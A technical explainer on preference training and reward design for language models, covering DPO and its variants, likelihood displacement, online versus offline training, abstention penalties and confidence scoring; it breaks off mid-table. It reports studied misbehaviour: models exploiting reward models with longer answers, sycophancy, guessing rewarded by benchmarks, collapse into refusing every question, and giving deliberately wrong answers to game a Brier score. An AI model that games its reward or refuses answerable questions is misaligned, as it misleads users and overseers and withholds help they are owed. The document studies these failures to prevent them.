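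They derived this correction but didn't train a model with it. They cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when software picked the highest-reward answer from several samples. The penalty needs a detector that recognises both the user's mistake and the model's agreement. Agreement is often implicit, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

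Other remedies change the judgements. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative labellers and a better balance between prompts where the user is right and those where the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who judge answers to their own prompts produce more sycophantic rewards, because they share the misconceptions in those prompts. The high figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on their own conversations, is consistent with this, but the datasets differ in many other ways that could explain it.

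After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised changes to training and to the model's system prompt, and more safeguards for honesty. Yang and colleagues argue that developers should also select pretraining text and example answers with sycophancy in mind. The agreement penalty can't replace this selection, because it only stops preference training from making the model more sycophantic than the reference model. OLMo 3 already scored 83.9% on social sycophancy before preference training.

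## Training directly on preference pairs

A language model can learn from preference judgements without a reward model or a policy gradient. The developer trains it directly on the judged pairs, with a loss that raises the log-probability of each preferred output relative to the rejected one. Training needs no rollouts, because both outputs already exist. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derives the best-known loss of this kind, DPO, from the objective that RLHF maximises.

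### From the penalised optimum to a loss on pairs

Rafailov and colleagues use the formula for RLHF's optimum in reverse. They treat any model p as the optimum for some unknown reward, which is then

r(u) = β log( p(u) / p_ref(u) ) + β log Z

Z depends on the prompt but not on the output. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so β log Z cancels. Let w be the preferred output and l the rejected one. The difference in reward is then β times the margin

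m = [log p(w) − log p_ref(w)] − [log p(l) − log p_ref(l)]

and the DPO loss is the negative log-probability of the labeller's choice:

loss = −log( 1 / (1 + e^(−βm)) )

Each log p is the sum of the token log-probabilities over a whole output. DPO measures how much each sum has changed from its value under the reference model and compares the two changes.

The earlier two-output example confirms the algebra. The reference probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, the rewards were 0 and 1, and at β = 0.5 the best model had probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. Half the log-ratio is −0.25 for the first output and 0.75 for the second. Neither equals the true reward, but they differ by 1, just as the true rewards do. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a language model can represent any reward in this way, up to a constant for each prompt.

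A training step moves the weights in the direction

β × (1 − predicted probability of the labeller's choice) × [∇log p(w) − ∇log p(l)]

The middle factor starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model learns the pair. When Rafailov and colleagues left this factor out, the model could degenerate. As in REINFORCE, all tokens of an output share one weight, which is positive for the preferred output and negative for the rejected one. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO and matched or beat it on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

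### A lower loss and a less likely preferred output

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred output a summed log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −42. After training with β = 0.1, the values are −45 and −60. The preferred output's log-probability has fallen by 5 and the rejected one's by 18, so the margin is 13. The loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.24, yet the model is now about 150 times less likely to write the preferred output.

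The loss would be the same if the preferred output had risen to −35 and the rejected one had fallen to −50, because DPO constrains only the margin. Which of these happens depends on how the weights move.

The probabilities of all outputs add up to 1, so any probability these two outputs lose must go to other outputs. The amount is negligible for these two alone, which together had a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. But all outputs depend on the same weights, so a step that makes one refusal less likely usually affects other refusals too. If a whole class of good outputs becomes 150 times less likely, the probability it loses goes to other kinds of output.

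If every output had its own adjustable score, DPO would always raise the preferred output's score. A real model instead computes a token's score by multiplying its internal state by a vector for that token, then converts the scores into probabilities. When training moves the internal state towards the preferred token's vector and away from the rejected token's, it also changes the scores of all other tokens.

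As a simplified example, let the vectors be (1, 0) for "No", (2, 1) for "Never" and (−1, 0) for "Yes", where the first number represents negation and the second represents emphasis. A developer trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never". The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is (−1, −1), which points away from negation. The table shows the effect of moving the internal state by twice that difference.

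| Token | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | −2 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Never (rejected) | −6 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| Yes | +2 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The margin has grown by 4, so the loss has fallen, but the model now usually gives the opposite of the preferred answer. The example leaves out the fact that training also changes the token vectors in a way that favours the preferred token. In a real model, this opposes the effect shown here.

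### Experiments on likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the log-probability of preferred outputs during successful training. They produced it by training on a single prompt that gave a statement and asked whether the model agreed, with one-token answers. They first trained each model on the preferred answers with the standard loss, then applied DPO. The table shows the largest drop during training, averaged over ten such prompts.

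| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", "sure" |

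A shift from "Yes" to "yes" is harmless. The shift to an opposite meaning occurred when the preferred and rejected tokens meant nearly the same thing, as in the simplified example.

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to each request, and a judge model ranked refusals above compliance. The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. After DPO, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on requests held out from training. The researchers were not also training for a competing goal, such as helpfulness, that could explain the drop.

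Their analysis led to a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. Let a be the sum of the model's internal states over the positions of the preferred output, and b the same sum for the rejected output. The score is a·b − a·a, which is high when the model represents the two outputs similarly. They tested the score on general chat data by training on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The probability of the preferred outputs fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of characters or words that differ between the outputs did not predict displacement.

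Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, which prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Most of the pairs that caused the problem contained two refusals or two compliant answers. A developer can therefore avoid much of the problem by choosing pairs whose responses differ in the property the training is meant to teach. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, so displacement must often be harmless there.

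*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) traces a similar failure to outputs missing from the preference data. In its constructed example, the data contain no evidence about certain outputs, but DPO still has to estimate their rewards because only a limited set of models is available. These estimates can be far too high, and DPO then shifts probability to those outputs from both the preferred and the rejected ones.

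### IPO bounds the margin

The DPO loss on a preference pair keeps falling as the margin, the difference in reward between the two outputs, grows. If some annotators preferred the other output, the loss would be lowest at a finite margin, but most datasets have only one judgement per pair. The best fit is then an infinite margin, and raising β only slows the margin's growth.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, question the assumption behind this, that a single reward for each output can replace judgements about pairs. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), their alternative, gives the margin a fixed target:

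loss = ( m − 1/(2τ) )²

where τ controls the strength of the KL penalty, as β does in DPO. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains where the target comes from. IPO rewards an output with its probability of beating a comparison output, which can't exceed 1, and the best model multiplies each reference probability by e raised to that probability divided by τ. Suppose the comparison output is equally likely to be either member of the pair. The preferred output ties with itself, which counts as half a win, and always beats the other, so its winning probability is 0.75. The rejected output's is 0.25. The difference is 0.5, and dividing it by τ gives the target.

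At τ = 0.1 the target margin is 5. In the worked example, the IPO loss rises from 25 at the start to 64 at a margin of 13, so IPO would reduce the margin. But values of −45 and −52 give a margin of 5 and a loss of zero, even though the preferred output's value has fallen by 5. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO limits the ratio of the two probabilities without keeping either near its reference value. Razin and colleagues accordingly found displacement with IPO as well as DPO.

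A bounded margin can also be too small to reverse a wrong ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO trains the gap between the two outputs' log-probabilities towards the reference model's gap plus the target. If the reference model gives the preferred output a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −42, the gap is −8. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so a perfect fit only raises the gap to −3, and the preferred output is still about 20 times less likely than the rejected one.

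The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) cites a small synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not. This result supports the argument about unbounded margins but doesn't show that IPO produces better chat models.

### SimPO averages instead of summing

Comparing summed log-probabilities puts long outputs at a disadvantage. Suppose the preferred output has 60 tokens and the rejected one 20.

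| Measure | Preferred, 60 tokens | Rejected, 20 tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | −48 | −20 | −28 |
| Average per token | −0.8 | −1.0 | +0.2 |

The preferred output already has the higher average log-probability per token, but its summed log-probability is 28 lower than the rejected output's. If a loss compares the sums, training has to raise the probability of a typical token in the long output from 0.45 to 0.72 just to make the sums equal, which teaches the model to make long text very predictable.

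DPO subtracts the reference model's summed log-probabilities, so both outputs start at zero, but length still affects how much their scores change during training. If the preferred output is the longer one, raising every token's log-probability by 0.1 adds 6 to its score and 2 to the shorter output's, which widens DPO's margin by 4. If the rejected output is the longer one, lowering every token's log-probability by 0.1 also widens the margin by 4, while making both outputs less likely. With averages instead of sums, neither change affects the difference. Razin and colleagues observed that in the pairs with the highest displacement scores, the rejected output was often the longer one, which is consistent with this effect of length on sums.

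SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, introduced, uses averages and drops the reference model:

loss = −log( 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) ), with x = β × (average for w − average for l) − γ

The constant γ is the margin by which the preferred output's score should exceed the other's. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows past γ, so γ does not cap the margin as IPO's target does.

Meng and colleagues compared the losses on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2, judged by a model and corrected for length. CPO uses summed log-probabilities without a reference model and adds the standard loss on the preferred output.

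| Loss | Mistral, base | Mistral, instruction-tuned | Llama 3, base | Llama 3, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 20.3% | 14.4% | 35.6% |
| CPO | 9.8% | 23.8% | 10.8% | 28.9% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

Replacing the averages with sums lowered SimPO's scores on the two Mistral models to 11.9% and 19.1%, and the models wrote long, repetitive text. Setting γ to zero lowered the scores only to 16.8% and 30.9%, so averaging matters more than γ. Training with SimPO also took about 20% less time than with a standard DPO implementation. SimPO's developers ran these comparisons themselves, though they tuned the rival losses too. On MT-Bench, another chat test, the losses scored nearly the same.

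SimPO also permits displacement. If the preferred output's average log-probability falls from −0.8 to −1.0 and the rejected output's falls from −1.0 to −2.0, the difference grows from 0.2 to 1.0. Meng and colleagues found that a larger γ tended to lower the preferred outputs' average log-probability, and that too large a γ made the generated text worse. SimPO also has no term that keeps the model near its starting point. In their runs, a small learning rate and varied data kept it close enough, but they warn that in principle a model could reach a low loss and still degenerate.

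### Adding the standard loss on the preferred output

The most direct remedy for displacement is to penalise it:

loss = DPO loss − λ log p(w)

In the worked example, the fall from −40 to −45 adds 5λ to the loss, while the wider margin reduces it by 0.45. The change therefore lowers the total loss only when λ is below 0.09.

This added term can train the model to write bad answers, because preference data record only that one output was better than another. If both answers comply with a harmful request, the term trains the model to write the less harmful one. In experiments on fresh rollouts, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) also observed that dividing the term by length could favour short answers (*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*).

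Evidence for the remedy is mixed. In the refusal experiment it prevented the drop in refusal rates, but filtering the pairs raised those rates further. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* proves that DPO with this term still fails on its constructed example. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no benefit from it, which they attribute to their preferred outputs not having become much less likely in the first place. CPO's low scores in the table can't be attributed to the term alone, because CPO also lacks a reference model. Developers can see whether a run needs the term by tracking the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected outputs separately.

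### Why the implicit reward generalises poorly

Any model trained with DPO is also a reward model, because β log(p/p_ref) scores every output. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared this implicit reward with an explicit one, which an added layer computes from the model's internal state at the end of the output. They trained both kinds of reward model from the same language models, on the same pairs and with the same Bradley–Terry loss.

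In a controlled test, the preferred answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases of those answers, the explicit models were right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so the implicit models had learned to rank the paraphrases backwards.

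This happens because the two rewards respond differently to a training step. An explicit reward is computed from the model's internal states, which largely encode meaning, so raising it for one answer also raises it for answers with similar states. An implicit reward is computed from token probabilities, which sum to one at each position, so making "yes" more likely as the first word can make "sure" less likely, even though the two mean the same.

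The next table gives the share of pairs that each kind ranked correctly in larger tests, averaged over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
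| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Differently worded mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit rewards do much better when the wording changes, but implicit rewards did better when chat-trained models judged mathematics and code. Razin, Lin and colleagues do not establish why.

They also tested a rival explanation, that an implicit reward model must learn to write good answers in order to recognise them. The task was to find a route that visits every point of a graph once and returns to the start. Implicit models distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for explicit models, but could not write a single valid route. The margin between valid and invalid routes can be large even when valid routes have a tiny probability. For example, if valid routes start at a probability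 of 10⁻¹², a thousandfold increase can be enough to rank them correctly but only raises their probability to 10⁻⁹.

One reason RLHF might outperform DPO when both learn from the same pairs is that an explicit reward model can reward a rollout that expresses a preferred answer in new words, whereas DPO may have made that wording less likely. However, the experiments measured how well the rewards rank answers, not the quality of the models trained with those rewards.

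### Stored pairs or fresh rollouts

Offline DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. In online DPO, the current model generates new outputs at every step, and a checker or reward model selects a preferred and a rejected one. Online DPO uses the same pairwise loss but requires more compute than offline DPO, because it has to generate and evaluate outputs during training. Semi-online DPO updates the model that generates the outputs only once every several steps.

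Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta compared all three with GRPO, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each pair had one correct and one incorrect rollout. For chat, a reward model scored the rollouts, and the best and worst formed a pair. They ran GRPO on fresh rollouts, without dividing by length. The chat columns use GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
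|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Using freshly generated text mattered much more than the choice between a pair loss and a policy gradient. Mathematics training did equally well when the model copy that generated the text was up to 100 steps old, but chat training became unstable at 100 steps.

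Displacement may be one reason for the advantage. If offline training moves probability from "No" to "Yes", nothing corrects the error, because no stored pair contains "Yes". An online run would soon sample "Yes", and the judge would reject it. The refusal experiment shows that pairs from the model's own outputs aren't enough if the developer collects them only once, before training.

Fresh rollouts also give the model more opportunity to exploit the judge. In the chat runs, answers grew longer because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores, and online training on chat alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. In mathematics, the answers could become very short if the developers didn't update the reference model during training.

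*CroCo* (2026), which trains models across languages, found the opposite ranking. Offline DPO improved its score by about 0.6 within 200 steps and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline and varied much more. *CroCo* attributes this to the separate reward model, whose biases online training amplifies step by step. In offline training the reward model only labels a fixed set of outputs, so the language model can't learn from new outputs that the reward model scores too highly. That can't be the whole explanation, since Lanchantin and colleagues also used a separate reward model for chat and gained a great deal from online training. Which method works better probably depends on how accurately the reward model scores the texts in question.

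The other argument for stored pairs is that they cost less than online training. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains research agents. Training these agents online requires costly interaction at every step, so it instead generates several attempts at each task in advance, pairs the two best with the two worst, and applies DPO to about 21,000 pairs. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) acknowledges studies that favour online training but argues that better offline losses are still worth developing, since many known weaknesses are specific to DPO.

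Online training works better when there is enough compute for rollouts and the judge remains reliable on new text, as a program that checks mathematical answers usually does. Stored pairs make more sense when the judgements come from people, when each rollout takes a lot of compute, or when the available reward model is easy to exploit. If there is a good judge but speed matters, semi-online training gives most of the benefit of online training and runs faster, because the developer can generate and score responses to many prompts in parallel between updates.

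## Rewarding correct answers, abstention and stated confidence

When a program can check answers, the simplest reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for anything else. This reward encourages guessing, because a guess might earn 1 while "I don't know" always earns 0. Developers can instead penalise wrong answers, or ask the model how confident it is and score the number it gives. However, a penalty can teach the model to refuse every question, and some ways of scoring confidence give it a higher reward for answering wrongly on purpose.

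### Why right-or-wrong grading pays for guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Even a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing has an expected score of about 0.003, compared with 0 for abstaining.

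One study examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If two models know the same facts, the one that guesses when unsure will score higher than the one that abstains. A developer who picks models by benchmark score will therefore favour guessing even if the training reward doesn't. Letting a model search for information reduces the number of questions it can't answer, but guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search fails.

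Training with the standard loss already produces wrong answers, before any reward training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The model learns that a date follows "was born on", but birthdays are arbitrary, so it can't infer the right one from a pattern. Later training could teach it to abstain on such questions, but only if the reward favors abstaining over guessing.

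### How a penalty sets the threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs L and abstaining earns 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected reward for answering is

p − (1 − p)L = (1 + L)p − L

When a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −L and abstaining earns 0, a model that is right with probability p has an expected reward of p − L(1 − p) for answering. This is positive only when p exceeds L/(1 + L), so a model that maximises expected reward answers above that threshold and abstains below it. At L = 3, the threshold is 75%. If the model gets a question right 90% of the time, its expected reward for answering is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so it should answer. At 50%, the expected reward is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so it should abstain.

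| Penalty L | Threshold | Expected reward at 90% | Expected reward at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.6 | −1 |
| 9 | 90% | 0 | −4 |

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error, as some school examinations have done. (They list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.) Stating the threshold matters because the right behaviour depends on it. A model that answers whenever it is at least 60% sure does well when the penalty L is 1 but badly when it is 9.

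### Accuracy lost to abstention

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with L = 1 using GRPO, the policy gradient method that compares rollouts for the same prompt. For comparison, they trained the same models with a right-or-wrong reward that counted abstention as wrong. They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other sets. In some runs the model received retrieved documents. The table gives the average percentages of correct and wrong answers, and the rest are abstentions.

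| Model | Documents | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Reward of 1, 0 or −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |

The right-or-wrong reward nearly eliminated abstention. The three-way reward produced 6 to 10 percentage points fewer correct answers than the right-or-wrong reward, but it avoided three to eight wrong answers for each correct one lost. Compared with the untrained model, the three-way reward increased correct answers for Llama with documents and reduced them by 1 to 4 points in the other three setups.

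The three-way reward works by comparing rollouts for the same question. If some rollouts abstain and the others are wrong, the abstentions have the higher reward and become more likely. If some rollouts are right, the abstentions have a lower reward than those, and training discourages them. On CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the Llama model abstained 84.5% of the time.

Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining. On CRAG with documents, a reward of −0.5 gave 57.7% correct and 26.9% wrong answers, 0 gave 56.6% and 19.4%, and 0.5 gave 50.5% and 15.8%. They prefer the neutral reward of 0 because it had the best "truthfulness" score, but that score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, which is what that reward trains the model to maximize. A hospital that considers an error much worse than a missing answer might well prefer the model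 trained with a reward of 0.5.

The right setting also depends on the model. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on four-option medical questions with an added "I don't know" option. Correct answers earned 1 and wrong ones −1, so a reward of r for abstaining sets the confidence threshold for answering at (1 + r)/2. The table gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

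| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

When refusing earned a reward of 0.3, Granite refused every question, while Qwen still got almost half of them right. Granite therefore earned 0.30 per question. The Granite model trained with a neutral reward for refusing would have earned about 0.32 under the same rule, because it still answered some questions and was usually right. The test had only about 100 questions, so this difference is not reliable, but refusing everything was not clearly the better strategy. Training Qwen with the neutral reward lowered its share of correct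 answers by almost 10 points compared with the untrained model, without reducing its errors.

On open-ended mathematics problems, by contrast, Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training, so the policy gradient had no abstentions to reinforce, and the model still never abstained afterwards. Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reward training, it gave 35% correct answers, 26% wrong answers and 39% abstentions, compared with 46% correct and 54% wrong originally. When they instead used "I don't know" for the questions the model had got wrong, abstentions dominated the fine-tuning data, and only 21% of the answers were correct at the same abstention reward.

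### How a model can learn to refuse everything

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action* that gradient training can lead to the wrong policy even when the penalty makes the right policy optimal. Suppose the model gets half its training questions right 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. With a penalty of L = 3, answering earns an average of 0.6 on the first kind and −1 on the second, so answering every question earns −0.2 on average. The best policy answers the first kind and abstains on the second, which earns 0.3 on average.

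Now suppose the model can't yet distinguish the two kinds and answers both with probability a = 0.88. Let v be the internal score that sets this probability, with a = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), and let v₀ be its value in the reference model. With a KL penalty of strength β, the gradient with respect to v is

a(1 − a) × [ −0.2 − β(v − v₀) ]

The −0.2 pushes the model towards refusal. When v falls below v₀, the second term becomes positive and pushes the model back towards answering. But the factor a(1 − a) multiplies both terms, and it is 0.106 at the start, 0.0099 when the model answers 1% of questions and 0.0001 when it answers 0.01%.

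The reward gradient shrinks because nearly every rollout is a refusal, and all refusals get the same reward. The gradient of the KL penalty shrinks because the penalty compares output probabilities, which barely change with v once the model almost always refuses. At β = 0.01, the two terms in the brackets balance only when the model answers about one question in 66 million. Refusing everything raises the reward from −0.176 to 0 and adds a KL penalty of only 0.021, because the reference model already refuses 12% of the time.

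The collapse does not show in the reward curve, because the mean reward rises towards zero, roughly as −1/t after t units of training. A developer can detect it by tracking how often the model answers questions it is known to get right.

RLHF penalizes the KL divergence from the trained model to the reference model, which stays finite as the probability of answering approaches zero. The divergence in the other direction becomes infinite, so penalizing that instead could prevent the model from always abstaining.

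Che and colleagues identify three conditions for the collapse. First, answering every question must lose reward on average. Second, the decision to answer must depend on a bounded signal that all questions share, so that discouraging answers to hard questions also discourages answers to easy ones. Third, the model must sample refusal as an action during training. If any of these conditions is missing, the collapse doesn't occur in the models they analyse. With a separate score for each question, the example settles at v = 62 for the 90% questions and v = −98 for the 50% questions, both of which give the right decision.

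The first condition is common on hard factual questions. Che and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark on which at least 33 of just over 36 public frontier models scored below zero at L = 1.

### How GRPO changes the penalty

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel the effect of the penalty L that the developer chose for wrong answers. Suppose seven of eight rollouts abstain, scoring 0, and one answers. If the answer is wrong and scores −3, the mean reward is −0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.99, so the answer's advantage is −2.65. If the answer is right and scores 1, its advantage is +2.65. The wrong answer counts exactly as much as the right one, as if L were 1.

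When answers are this rare, the threshold therefore falls from 75% to 50%, and it would be 50% for any value of L. For questions between the two thresholds, GRPO makes answers more likely when they are rare and less likely when they are more common. Che and colleagues calculate that the model ends up answering about one time in G, where G is the number of rollouts per group. The abstention rate on these questions then depends on the group size instead of the penalty.

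Some developers discard groups in which every rollout has the same reward and sample new ones. This doesn't prevent the collapse. The discarded groups would have contributed nothing to the policy gradient, so the expected push towards refusal per rollout stays the same.

### Live tests of the collapse

Che and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions that met the first condition. The model's first token had to be one of two, one for answering and the other for refusing. They used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so GRPO's distortion could not cause a collapse.

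On 500 separate questions that the model usually answered correctly, the median probability of answering fell from essentially 1 to at most 0.008 within ten updates in all three runs. By update 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not forgotten the answers. Both the reward gradient and the gradient of the KL penalty on the decision to answer had become almost zero.

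A control run used the same questions but removed the reward signal from the hard ones. The median probability of answering stayed at 1, so the rewards on hard questions had caused the model to abstain on easy ones.

A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten updates, although the model already declined about half the questions it could answer. It stayed near zero for about 6,000 updates and then recovered, reaching a median of 1 but a mean of only 0.65. The theory predicts this late recovery, because the model slowly learns to separate easy questions from hard ones. Few developers would keep training for that long once the model had stopped answering.

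The proof doesn't cover ordinary transformers. It assumes that separate parameters control answers and refusals, and that one adjustable number shifts the decision for every question, whereas a transformer uses the same weights for everything. The experiments suggest that the collapse can still happen in transformers, but Che and colleagues tested only a forced choice at the first token, not refusals in the model's own words. Both models they tested belong to the Qwen2.5 family.

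The *TruthRL* results show that a penalty doesn't always cause a collapse. Che and colleagues point out that it used L = 1, where GRPO's distortion makes no difference, and that its training questions may have been easy enough for answering to earn a positive reward on average. The second explanation doesn't fit the runs without documents very well. The Qwen model trained on right-or-wrong rewards got 35% of the CRAG test questions right and 65% wrong, so answering every question would have lost reward on average. The model trained with the three-way reward still answered about a third of them and was right on 74% of those. Its training evidently separated many of its good answers from its bad ones, which may have prevented a collapse.

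### Scoring a stated confidence

A developer can train a model to answer every question and state a confidence c between 0 and 1, instead of training it to abstain. In use, software shows the answer only if c exceeds a threshold, which the developer can change without retraining.

The confidence needs a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is highest when the model states its true probability of being right. The Brier score does this. It gives 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer and 1 − c² for a wrong one. If the true probability is p, the expected score is

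p[1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p)[1 − c²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Only the last term contains c, and it is zero when c = p. A model that is right half the time does best by stating a confidence of 0.5, which earns 0.75 on average.

But the model also chooses the answer. Because the Brier score rewards predictable results, the model can earn 1 every time by deliberately giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. On any question the model isn't certain of, this earns more on average than trying to answer correctly.

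Adding a reward α for a correct answer changes the honest model's expected score to

αp + 1 − p(1 − p) = 1 + p(p + α − 1)

A deliberate error still earns 1, so answering honestly has a higher expected score when p exceeds 1 − α. At α = 0.5, deliberate errors score higher on average for questions the model gets right less than half the time. At α = 1, answering honestly has an expected score of 1 + p², which is above 1 whenever the model has any chance of being right.

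| Chance of being right | Deliberate error, either score | Honest, Brier alone | Honest, Brier plus 1 for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0.91 | 1.81 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.91 | 1.01 |

Damani and colleagues introduced the combination with α = 1 in 2025 as reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). Its incentive is weak on hard questions. When the model has a 10% chance of answering correctly, an honest attempt earns only 0.01 more than a deliberate error (last row). Che and colleagues therefore recommend setting α above 1. At α = 2, the advantage rises to 0.11.

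They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model this way, with α = 2, on the same mixture that had caused the collapse. The share of questions on which the model's confidence passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. However, they read the confidence from the model's internal state with a small added layer, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would learn to state its confidence equally well in words.

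### Which confidence rewards can be gamed

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, give a general test. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer stated with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. An honest model with a probability p of being right earns

p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p)

Suppose an answer is correct with probability p, and stating confidence c earns f(c) if the answer is correct and g(c) if it is wrong. The expected reward is p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c). For a proper score, small changes in c have no first-order effect on this value when c = p, so a slight rise in p changes it at the rate f(p) − g(p). Improving the answer never lowers the expected reward as long as a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the same stated confidence. In a sensible score, f rises with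 confidence and g falls, so the developer only has to check this condition near c = 0.

The table applies the test to several rewards.

| Reward | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Can a deliberate error pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | No |
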